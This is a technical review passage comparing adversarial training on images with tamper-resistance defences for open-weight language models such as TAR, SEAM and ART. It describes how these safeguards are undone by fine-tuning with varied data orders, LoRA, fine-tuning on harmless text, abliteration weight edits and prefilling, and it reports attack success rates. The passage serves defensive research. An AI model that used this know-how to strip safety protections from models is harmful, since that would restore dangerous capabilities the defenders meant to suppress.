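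The adapted MLAC did resist tampering, but less than TAR, and it damaged general knowledge more. The methods may differ in more than the choice of loss, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from that choice.

As in catastrophic overfitting, the outer loop learned to do well against a limited part of an attack, and an attacker who continued could get past it. But in catastrophic overfitting, a network first gains robustness to strong attacks and then suddenly loses it. Tamirisa and colleagues don't show such a loss. The weakness was also visible during training, because the attacker recovered within the 64 simulated steps, whereas a defender who trains against FGSM sees an almost perfect loss and has to run another attack to discover the problem.

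The remedies differ as well. N-FGSM changes the inner attack, and GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the loss close enough to linear for that attack to work. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the simulated attack and changed the defender's objective for the attacked model. So the cross-entropy failure is a warning that the outer loop can take shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that catastrophic overfitting occurs in weight space.

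A defender may also reduce the loss by making the simulated attack's particular settings ineffective, as rescaling the weight did in the taxi model. TAR's simulated biology attackers used only two learning rates, one twice the other. Exploding gradients in TAR models also raise the concern that TAR's resistance may depend on the attacker's optimiser.

### How to test for a collapse

Wong and colleagues discovered the collapse by running a strong attack repeatedly during training. The comparison of TAR's inner-loop lengths can't reveal such a collapse, because each model was attacked only after the outer loop had finished. A low plateau for the eight-step version could mean that it never gained much resistance, or that it gained some and lost it.

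A direct test would be to train the same model against simulated attacks of 1, 8 and 64 steps, saving its weights every 50 outer steps. Researchers would then attack each saved model twice, once with the short attack used in training and once with a 500-step attack on new text, using the learning rate that works best against that model. If catastrophic overfitting occurred, post-attack accuracy under the long attack would fall at first and then suddenly rise, while accuracy under the short attack stayed low or kept falling. If accuracy under the long attack never fell, the simulated attack was probably just too weak.

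The test would need several random seeds, since the seed seems to have mattered so much for early random-start versions of FGSM. It should also include runs with the same total number of simulated steps, such as 6,000 outer steps with an eight-step attack and 750 outer steps with a 64-step attack. Otherwise, a benefit from more computation could look like a benefit from a longer horizon.

This wouldn't add much compute to training a defence like TAR. Saving the weights every 50 steps of a 750-step run gives 15 models, and attacking each for 500 steps takes 7,500 steps of fine-tuning. That is about 16% of the 48,000 steps that TAR already simulates, though trying several learning rates would multiply the total. If a collapse occurred, the defender could go back to the last saved model that still resisted the long attack.

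## Robust overfitting: when resistance fails to carry over to new data or new runs

A network can resist a strong attack on its training images and still fail against the same attack on new ones. This gap usually widens late in adversarial training, as robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this *robust overfitting* in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

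Catastrophic overfitting happens within a couple of passes over the data. The model resists weak attacks much better than strong ones, so a strong attack on a few training pictures reveals the problem. Robust overfitting develops over many passes, and the model resists the same attack better on training pictures than on test pictures. No attack on the training pictures, however strong, can reveal that difference.

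Rice and colleagues also showed that robust accuracy can decline without a sudden collapse. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data with the random-start version of FGSM, robust accuracy eventually collapsed suddenly with a step size of 10. A step size of 7 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy on test images still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training.

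### Training for too long on images

In their main experiments, Rice and colleagues trained against ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100 passes and again after 150. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6%. Accuracy on clean test pictures rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The same thing happened on other datasets:

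| Dataset | Attack radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a model that others had published, and its accuracy fluctuated a lot between passes through the training data. But the decline also appeared when they measured the size of input changes differently, when they used smoother learning-rate schedules, and in networks of every width they tried.

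The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the saved version of the network with the best robust accuracy. TRADES, a leading method at the time, penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked pictures, and its developers had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from ordinary PGD training with early stopping, using the same type of network and the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new algorithms.

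Choosing the best version by its test accuracy can slightly inflate the result, so the researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller network, with 1,000 training pictures set aside for the choice. This gave 53.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose on the test set. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or blanking out part of each picture, didn't beat early stopping when used alone. Adding pictures labelled by another classifier was the only clear improvement, and it still needed early stopping.

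### Memorised labels and generated pictures

Adversarial training trains the network to give the original label with full confidence everywhere in the perturbation ball. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that this target is too strict for some pictures. If a cat looks a bit like a dog, a sensible classifier might give "cat" a probability of only 60% after the worst permitted change, but the training target is still 100%. The network learns the easier pictures first and later memorises the hard ones, and this memorisation makes it less robust on new pictures.

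Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes are far apart doesn't refute this explanation, because a label can be correct throughout the ball even if training on 50,000 pictures doesn't justify high confidence in it.

Dong and colleagues first checked that networks can memorise labels under attack. A network trained with TRADES on randomly labelled pictures still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on them. PGD training failed to converge on random labels, which they attribute to unstable gradients. They also found no robust overfitting when the radius was small. When they trained two networks from different random starts, largely the same pictures were hard for both, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

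The last two findings have other possible explanations. A smaller ball makes the whole problem easier, and a picture may be hard because it is unusual, whatever confidence its label demands. Changing the training directly gives stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues kept a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's past predictions for each picture and added a penalty for departing from it:

$$L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)+w\,\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

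Here $f_\theta$ gives the network's predicted probabilities and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss now penalizes a sudden jump in confidence on a picture after many passes of low confidence. On CIFAR-10, under a standard suite of four attacks called AutoAttack, the drop in robust accuracy from the best version to the final one shrank from 5.9 points to about 1, and final robust accuracy rose from 41.8% to 49.6%. This supports the idea that overconfidence on hard pictures plays a large part in robust overfitting.

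If memorisation is the problem, more pictures should help, because a network can't easily memorise a picture it rarely sees. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself. They kept the amount of training fixed at 400 passes of 50,000 pictures each, but replaced most of the pictures in each pass with generated ones:

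| Generated pictures available | Robust accuracy of best version | Robust accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 20 million | 64.3% | 64.2% |

The decline practically disappears with 500,000 generated pictures, as it does with 20 million. Every row used the same number of training steps, so long training can't be the whole cause. The decline depends on having too few different examples for that much training. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the remedy worked without any photographs from outside the dataset. Wang and colleagues note that researchers still debate the underlying cause, but this result fits the memorisation account well.

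### What a defender of weights can overfit to

The TAR objective averages over simulated fine-tuning runs, so each run plays the role that a training image plays in adversarial training on inputs. A run depends on the attacker's text, the order of that text, and optimiser settings such as the learning rate. The defender could train the model to resist particular texts, orders or settings without making it resistant in general.

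The order matters because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. In the taxi model, suppose the weight is 2 euros per kilometre and the attacker has two 3-kilometre trips, with fares of 9 and 15 euros. At a learning rate of 0.01, training on the 9-euro fare first and the 15-euro fare second moves the weight to about 2.69. The reverse order gives about 2.62. The gap is small after two steps, but a real attack takes hundreds of steps on a far more complicated loss, where small differences can grow.

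Some evidence suggests that TAR's resistance carries over to new text. In the 1,000-step attack, Tamirisa and colleagues used biology text that they had kept out of the defence's training, and the attacker's loss stayed above 7. It is harder to judge whether resistance carries over to runs with new optimiser settings, because a very different learning rate amounts to a new kind of attack.

TAR simulated six attackers over 750 outer steps, so each was used about 125 times. Each CIFAR-10 image has been repeated about as many times when robust overfitting begins. But two runs of the same simulated attacker can differ if the attacker gets the text in a different order each time.

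### The shuffling fault in TAR

That condition turned out to matter. Tamirisa and colleagues had set random seeds to control how their text was shuffled, but the Hugging Face software that fed the text to their models overrode these with a default seed. As a result, their original test attacks used only orders that had also been used in training.

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the text. Tamirisa and colleagues then found and corrected the fault. They ran a 1,000-step attack on the biology model five times, with a different seed each time. In all five, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps. After that, the runs varied much more.

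TAR may have overfitted to the attack runs used in training. It would have learned to block the particular data orders that recurred in the outer loop, so the original tests would have been like measuring robust accuracy on training images. This is a serious possibility because the training and test orders overlapped.

The other explanation is that the variation is ordinary chance. TAR may weaken at some point in any long attack, and the order of the text may determine when. If so, TAR was no more resistant to the orders used in its training than to others, and the fault only hid the variation by limiting which orders the tests could use. The consistency of the original results doesn't show which explanation is right, because repeating an attack in the same order gives much the same result whether or not the defender trained on that order.

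The timing of the failures suggests they were due to chance rather than memorisation. Each simulated attack lasted only 64 steps, so a defence that had memorised particular orders would probably have struggled early with unfamiliar ones. The defence actually held for about 500 steps in every run. This isn't conclusive, because there were only five runs and an early difference could take hundreds of steps to show up in the loss.

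A direct test would attack one TAR model using, say, twenty data orders from its training and twenty new ones. If the model failed sooner on average under the new orders, it would have overfitted to the old ones. If the two groups had the same average and spread, chance would be the better explanation. Repeating the test on training checkpoints would show whether any gap grew with the number of outer steps, as it does in robust overfitting on images.

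The variation is a security problem on either interpretation, because an attacker can try many orders and keep the best result. If each order had an independent one-in-five chance of success at 1,000 steps, an attacker who tried ten orders would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Generating more data would be partly easier for weights than for images, because a new data order takes only a new seed and a language model can write new text. But running the simulated attacks takes a lot of compute. TAR's 750 outer steps provide only 750 simulated attacks, however varied the text, whereas Wang and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand different pictures to close the gap on images. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since each attack contains many batches of text and several points at which TAR measures its loss. Still, they suggest that a defender can't copy the remedy from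 images at the same scale.

### Flat regions of the loss

Another remedy for robust overfitting on images is to perturb the weights, even though no attacker can change them. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) starts from a CIFAR-10 network that, after 200 passes through the training data, had 84% robust accuracy on training pictures and 43% on test pictures. The researchers moved its weights in random directions, attacked the pictures afresh for each changed network, and measured how fast the loss rose. Up to pass 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, moving the weights raised the loss only slowly. After that, the same movements raised it steadily faster as the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

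Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, therefore adds a second inner attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in S} L(\theta+v,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The defender uses PGD to find the change $\delta_i$ to each picture, then makes a SAM-style update on the attacked pictures, where $v$ is the change to the weights. One uphill step to find $v$ was enough for good results.

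The set $V$ limits the change in each layer $l$ to a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights:

$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|$$

This handles the simplest rescaling problem, because the permitted changes grow and shrink with each layer's weights.

In a comparison table by Wang and colleagues, a network trained with weight perturbation had 56.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.4% for one from Rice and colleagues. Both had clean accuracy of about 85%. The Rice network was twice as wide, so size doesn't explain the difference, but other details of training may have contributed. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the method's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. It also reports that large weight perturbations reduce robust accuracy, perhaps because the network uses some of its capacity to withstand them.

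Flatness is a fairly good sign of a small gap between training and test robustness. Dong and colleagues compared four proposed measures, including on models trained with random labels, and found flatness in the weights the most reliable. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high robust test accuracy. In the 2020 comparison of training methods, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Training had stopped at about 60% robust accuracy on the training pictures, so test accuracy couldn't be very high even with a small gap.

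### Flatness against an attacker who fine-tunes

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use almost the same inner step against attackers who actually change the weights. They first showed that ordinary unlearning is easy to undo. They made the chat model Zephyr-7B unlearn the biology in WMDP with negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to avoid the answers in a set of unwanted examples. One pass of fine-tuning on just 20, 40 or 60 examples of the removed material made it give harmful answers again.

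They then added SAM to the unlearning:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss is low when the model has suppressed the material, and the simulated attacker tries to raise it. With SAM's single uphill step and a small $\rho$, the forget part is approximately

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|_2$$

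The combined loss therefore penalises a steep slope as well as a high forget loss. Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 0.1, with slopes of 1 and 10. With $\rho=0.01$, the combined loss is 0.11 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the first, which is harder to change with a small step.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently made unlearning more resistant to relearning, both on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. It also helped against adversarial prompts. Other ways of smoothing the loss, including averaging the weights over the course of training, helped too. Because these methods work in different ways, their shared success is better evidence that flatness matters than SAM's success alone would be.

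They also argue that the method reduces curvature, but this part of the argument is weaker. If we set aside the retain loss, the approximate objective stops improving where

$$\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=-\rho Hv$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss and $v$ is the direction of its gradient. The size of $Hv$ is then the slope divided by $\rho$. With a slope of 0.1 and $\rho=0.01$, it is 10, which is far from flat. The curvature is small only if the slope is much smaller than $\rho$. Even then, the argument covers only one direction, and an attacker with different data may move the weights in another.

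Flatness could plausibly explain why relearning from a few dozen examples becomes harder, because such a short attack may not move the weights far. It gives much less reason to expect resistance to long attacks. The slope penalty is similar to Booster's, and a steep drop just outside a small flat region would defeat both. SAM-unlearning did erode in the 72-run study, but Zloczower and colleagues had adapted it to protect refusals, so that result isn't a direct test of unlearning.

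The success of weight perturbation on images is also only weak evidence for its use against fine-tuning, because flatness in the weights helps image robustness carry over to new pictures, whereas in unlearning it directly limits what a small change to the weights can do. Unlike TAR's simulated runs, the bounded attack involves no sequence of training steps, so the defender can't overfit to a particular order. The defender could still overfit to the text used to compute the forget loss.

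### Early stopping for tamper resistance

There is little published evidence on how the number of outer steps affects tamper resistance. TAR used 750 for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals, and MLAC used 50,000. The final MLAC model still resisted attackers well, which suggests that many outer steps don't necessarily ruin a defence. But an earlier version might have resisted them better, because a defence can overfit and still work well. On images, a network that has lost 8 points to robust overfitting is still far more robust than an undefended one.

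Tamirisa and colleagues tracked the losses in TAR's simulated attacks, which improved during training. This is like tracking robust accuracy on the training pictures, which also keeps improving during robust overfitting. Attacking saved versions of the model, as in the test for a collapse, could also detect a gradual decline in resistance, provided the attacks used text, orders and settings that the outer loop never used. If robust overfitting occurred, post-attack accuracy would gradually rise under these held-out attacks while the simulated attacks kept getting weaker.

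On images, this check takes little computation. Attacking 1,000 held-out pictures after each pass adds about 2% to the work of attacking the other 49,000. For weights, it takes much more, because results vary between seeds. TAR's results began to vary only after about 500 steps, so one short attack per version could miss the problem. Attacking 15 saved versions for 1,000 steps in five different orders would take 75,000 steps, more than the 48,000 that TAR simulated in training. A defender could cut this to 22,500 steps by running one 500-step attack on every version and the five longer attacks on only the best three.

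The attacks used to choose a version of a defence can't also serve as its final test, for the same reason that Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 pictures. In TAR's case, the two roles overlapped. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of their 26 test attacks early in the project, but added others that they found broke intermediate versions of the method. This made the tests more demanding, but some of the attacks had already influenced the defence's design, so the results may overstate how well it would resist attacks its developers had never tried.

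## Attacks of a kind not used in training

Tamirisa and colleagues kept finding new attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. Research on images gives a reason to expect this, since a network trained to resist one kind of change usually resists other kinds much less well. Training it on several kinds at once makes it less resistant to each than training on that kind alone. The same pattern appears in attacks on weights, although a new attack may lead to weights that the old one could also have reached.

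### Different limits on a change

The usual perturbation ball for images limits the largest change to any single pixel value. A defender can instead limit the sum of all the changes. On the scale of 0 to 255, one attacker might be allowed to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 4 each. Another might be allowed changes that add up to 2,000, enough to change 20 values by 100 each. Each attacker can make some changes that the other can't.

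Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against each of these attackers and against both. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever attack works better on each picture:

| Training | Clean pictures | Up to 4 per value | Total of 2,000 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
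| Limit per value | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Limit on the total | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The network trained with the per-value limit lost most of its robustness when the limit changed. Training with the limit on the total carried over much better, so robustness can transfer between two kinds of attack much better in one direction than the other. Without any conflict between the two kinds, the network trained on both could have scored up to 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' scores, but it scored about 5 points less. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

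Small rotations and shifts gave a similar result. When the attacker could either change pixel values or rotate and shift the picture, the network trained with the per-value limit scored 8.7%, and a network trained only on rotated and shifted pictures scored zero. A network trained on both kinds of attack scored 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

The loss of accuracy was much larger on handwritten digits. The best network scored 52.4% against an attacker who could choose among three different limits on the size of a change, while separate networks, each trained against one of these attacks, scored at least 71.8% against that attack. Part of this gap arose because gradients had become useless for training.

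### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Suppose an input has one strong value, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1), and 10,000 weak values. Each weak value averages 0.02 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1, so it is mostly noise. The sum of the weak values averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

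An attacker who can change every value by 0.04 can reverse the average of the weak values, but can hardly affect the strong one. An attacker who can change the values by a total of 2 can reverse the strong value, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2 out of 200. A classifier can therefore resist the first attacker by using the strong value, or the second by using the weak ones.

The classifier can't resist both an attack that reverses the weak values and one that reverses the strong value. An altered input whose strong value points to +1 and whose weak values point to −1 may be a +1 example whose weak values an attacker reversed, or a −1 example whose strong value an attacker reversed. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, an average of 50%, which is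 no better than guessing.

Results on real pictures are less extreme, with 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a network that resists two attacks separately may still fail against a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation or shift with smaller changes to pixel values, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing the two pixel-value attacks lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

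### TAR and LoRA

All the attackers simulated in TAR's training updated every weight in the model. Two of the 26 test attackers used LoRA instead, too few to affect the average much. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range. Qi and colleagues repeated the LoRA attack and confirmed that it largely broke the safeguard.

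This failure differs from the one on images, where changing the limit on perturbations lets the attacker use pictures that the defender never considered. LoRA doesn't give the attacker access to any new weights, because $W_0+BA$ is just another weight matrix, which full fine-tuning could in principle produce too. TAR had made harmful versions of the model hard to find with full fine-tuning, but an attacker could still find them with LoRA.

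A defence that fully solved the bounded problem, resisting every change to the weights up to a given size, would work however the attacker searched for a change. A defence trained on simulated fine-tuning has no such guarantee, even for weights that the simulated attacker could have reached. Kinds of attack therefore have to be distinguished by the attacker's training procedure as well as by the size of the change.

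### Adding the missing attack

The obvious response is to add each successful attack to the defender's training. Tamirisa and colleagues did this for an attacker who fine-tunes partly on harmless text and partly on the forbidden subject. They compared biology models trained with and without it:

| Simulated attackers | Accuracy after all 26 attacks | Accuracy after mixed-text attacks |
|---|---|---|
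| Without the mixed-text attacker | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the mixed-text attacker | 35.2% | 29.7% |

The patch brought accuracy under the mixed-text attacks close to random guessing. The test attacks ran for 500 steps, compared with 64 in training, and used the two kinds of text in the opposite order, so the defence worked against more than one exact sequence.

The patch also seems to have helped against other attacks. The overall average fell by 9.7 points, which is a total of about 252 points across the 26 attacks. The two mixed-text attacks account for 58 of these, so the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average. This is more encouraging than the results on images, where adding a second kind of attack made the network lose some resistance to the first. However, the comparison involves only one pair of trained models, and the patched model was still weak against LoRA.

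Tamirisa and colleagues expect future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. They didn't train TAR against LoRA, so their results don't show whether this would work or how it would affect the model's resistance to other attacks.

### Whether patching converges

If attacks fell into a small number of families, and resistance to a few attacks in each family protected against the rest, a defender could keep adding attacks to training until new ones stopped working. The 8-point improvement against other attacks is some evidence that these conditions hold.

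There are several reasons to doubt that tamper resistance will soon extend to kinds of attack not used in training. Attackers choose their methods after the model is released and can combine them, just as attacks on image classifiers can both rotate and perturb a picture. Qi and colleagues point out that an open model can be changed in an enormous number of ways. TAR's weakness to LoRA also shows that switching to another familiar training method can be enough to defeat a defense.

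Adding attack types also takes more computation, which Tramèr and Boneh note grows in proportion to the number of types in their training. TAR avoids this by picking one of its six simulated attackers at random for each outer step, so each new attacker reduces the training against the others unless training gets longer. Running all six each time and training on the worst would take 288,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning instead of 48,000.

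That extra computation might not help much. Tramèr and Boneh compared training on the worst attack for each picture with training on the average of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on the worst attack scored 61.1% against either pixel-value attack, and the one trained on the average scored 59.4%. If the same holds for attacks on weights, TAR's averaging matters less than its choice of attacks.

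One could test whether patching converges by sorting known attacks into families, training defences against one family, then two, then three, and always testing on families left out of training. If patching converges, post-attack accuracy on the left-out families should keep falling towards chance as more families are added to training. If it stays high and accuracy falls only for the families used in training, the defender is repeating the cycle seen with image classifiers, in which each new defence lasts until somebody tries a different attack.

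### Recovery through harmless text

An attacker may not need text on the forbidden subject. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on its *retain set*, the text its developers had used to preserve harmless knowledge. They largely restored the model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, both with the original attack code and with their own.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless questions and answers, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Harmless text shouldn't contain the missing knowledge, so they conclude that these defences, like ordinary unlearning, may only hide it.

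The evidence for TAR is weaker than this argument suggests, because its retain set for biology is related to the forbidden subject. Tamirisa and colleagues collected biology text, used a language model to label the passages about cellular biology, and put the rest in the retain set. An attacker who trains on this text could learn some biology that helps with the test questions. The labelling may also have missed some relevant passages.

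Text from a more distant subject had much less effect in an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, who fine-tuned TAR models on economics. The biology model's accuracy rose by about 5 points on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on the forbidden biology questions. The chemistry model's accuracy on forbidden questions fell from 28.4% to 27.5%. But the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest in TAR's biology training. Qi and colleagues used a higher rate that also changed during the attack, so the difference in results could come from the text or from the settings. Repeating the economics experiment with the settings that worked on the retain set would distinguish these explanations.

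For RepNoise, the 100 examples contained no harmful answers, so they can't have taught the model much. They may have restored its tendency to use knowledge it still had. This is also concealment, but it is weaker evidence about factual knowledge than a similar result for an unlearned subject would be.

Concealment helps explain why the kind of attack matters so much. If the knowledge is still in the weights, anything that restores access to it will work, including LoRA, training on harmless text or a direct edit. An attacker has to supply the knowledge only when the model never learned it, as with O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data.

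Concealment could still be useful if every practical way around it took a lot of effort. A defender could simulate attacks that use only retained text, as Tamirisa and colleagues did for chemistry and computer security but not for biology. That would address one more kind of attack, but it wouldn't protect against attacks that don't involve fine-tuning.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such attacks on models trained with TAR or SEAM to keep refusing harmful requests. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and prefilling controls how the model's answer begins. Neither uses gradient-based training. They report that these attacks raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and benchmark.

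Nearly all of the rise came from the weight edit. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised SEAM's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% on one benchmark and from 0% to 96% on another. TAR's rose less, from 5% to 26% and from 4% to 62%. On a third benchmark, TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of requests before any attack, so "below 10%" doesn't describe every case.

For these figures, Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. With a single version, chosen beforehand on other requests, the success rate on the first benchmark was still 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, about the same as without an attack. With ten versions, the rates were 70% for SEAM and 15% for TAR. The edit therefore broke SEAM easily, while TAR kept a good deal of resistance to an attack it had never trained against.

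Some of TAR's resistance may come from damage to the model, since its general knowledge score was also much lower than the undefended model's. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences, and their TAR simulated only 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 64 in the original. Their results therefore don't directly measure the model that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

### Training against the weight edit

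Kuo and colleagues then turned the edit into a new inner attack. Their defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), has an outer step much like TAR's:

1. Simulate the edit at each layer and keep the version that most lowers the model's loss on harmful answers.
2. Compute the gradient that would make harmful answers less likely in the edited model.
3. Apply that gradient to the original weights, while also training the original model to refuse harmful requests.

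In a separate comparison on the same 8-billion-weight model, they measured attack success under fine-tuning and under the weight edit:

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR's rate under the edit is far higher here than in the first experiment, so comparing defences within the table is safer than comparing them across experiments. ART closely fits the lesson from images, since it lowered the success of the edit by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning.

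Adding ART to TAR protected against both attacks with almost no loss compared with either defence alone, and resistance to fine-tuning even improved. So these two defences didn't conflict in the way Tramèr and Boneh found for defences against different limits on pixel changes. Other combinations didn't always work as well. SEAM with ART still had a success rate of 78.0% under the edit, 13 points worse than ART alone.

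ART also helped against one attack that it hadn't simulated. On a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, it lowered the success rate of the weight edit from 93% to 49% and that of prefilling from 20% to 5%. But the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none, so part of the gain may come from refusing all kinds of requests more often. Even with TAR and ART combined, the weight edit still succeeded on two thirds of harmful requests.

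### Perturbing the activations

*Latent adversarial training* falls between attacks on inputs and attacks on weights. The simulated attacker changes the activations in the middle of the network. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activations at a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the network, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

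As with pictures, the attacker chooses a new bounded change for each example, so Danskin's theorem still applies. But $\delta$ can put the network into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. It can also imitate the effect of some weight changes. Editing the weights before the chosen layer affects the rest of the network only through that layer's activations, so a defence that fully solved the problem would cover any such edit that changes those activations by no more than $\varepsilon$. Editing the later layers changes $g_\theta$ itself, which the objective doesn't cover.

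Some evidence suggests that perturbing activations, which lie between inputs and weights, helps. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that used latent adversarial training to improve defences against kinds of attack left out of training. Vaccine, which also perturbs activations, lowered the success of both attacks in the ART comparison, but its protection weakened under the long fine-tuning attacks by Zloczower and colleagues.

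In the experiments by Che and colleagues, adding latent adversarial training to RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside WMDP, brought no clear benefit:

| Accuracy on biology questions | RMU | RMU with latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 26% | 32% |
| After the best input attack | 34% | 39% |
| After the best tampering attack | 57% | 64% |

The attacks raised accuracy by almost the same amount in both models, and the model with latent training started with higher accuracy. This is only one combination, and each column reports one version of the model, chosen for its balance of unlearning and usefulness. Still, the result shows that perturbing activations during training doesn't automatically make a safeguard resistant to changes in the weights.

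### Predicting attacks on inputs from attacks on weights

The comparison with RMU was part of a larger study of whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. A TAR model released by its developers brought the total to 65 models. They attacked the models in eleven ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the activations or the weights.

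Models that were more vulnerable to tampering, whether by fine-tuning or by changes to activations, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more of the suppressed knowledge than the best prompt attack did. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a cautious estimate, likely to err on the high side, of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve. This is plausible, since fine-tuning can make a model behave as if a successful prompt were always present.

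Three numbers per model were enough to account for 89% of the variation in how the models responded to the eleven attacks. If each attack exploited a separate weakness, it would take about eleven. This is the best evidence that attacks fall into a few families, and so that patching might eventually converge. But a new attack could expose a weakness that none of these eleven exploits.

Fine-tuning on harmless text had effects similar to those of prompt attacks that don't use gradients, while fine-tuning on biology text had effects unlike those of any other attack. This fits the distinction between removing knowledge and concealing it, because harmless text and prompts can only bring out what a model already knows, whereas biology text can also teach the model what it doesn't know.

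Resistance to prompt attacks is a much weaker indicator of resistance to tampering. Across the best versions of each method, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy on the biology questions by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the strongest tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. With one form of circuit breaking, accuracy rose by only 2 points under prompt attacks but by 40 under tampering. TAR had the smallest rise under tampering, from 28% to 36%, but the model could barely hold a conversation, so the small rise may reflect damage to the model more than resistance.

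The correlation also doesn't show that training against one kind of attack protects against the other. A method that suppresses a subject only weakly could be vulnerable to both, with neither weakness causing the other. Since 64 of the models were made with just eight methods, they provide much less independent evidence than 64 unrelated models would. Among the best versions of the eight methods, ELM was the most vulnerable to both kinds of attack and TAR was among the least vulnerable, but the other six show no clear link between the two vulnerabilities.

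In the comparison by Kuo and colleagues, the weight edit succeeded more often than fine-tuning against TAR, SEAM and Vaccine. A developer who tested those defences only with fine-tuning would therefore have underestimated the risk.

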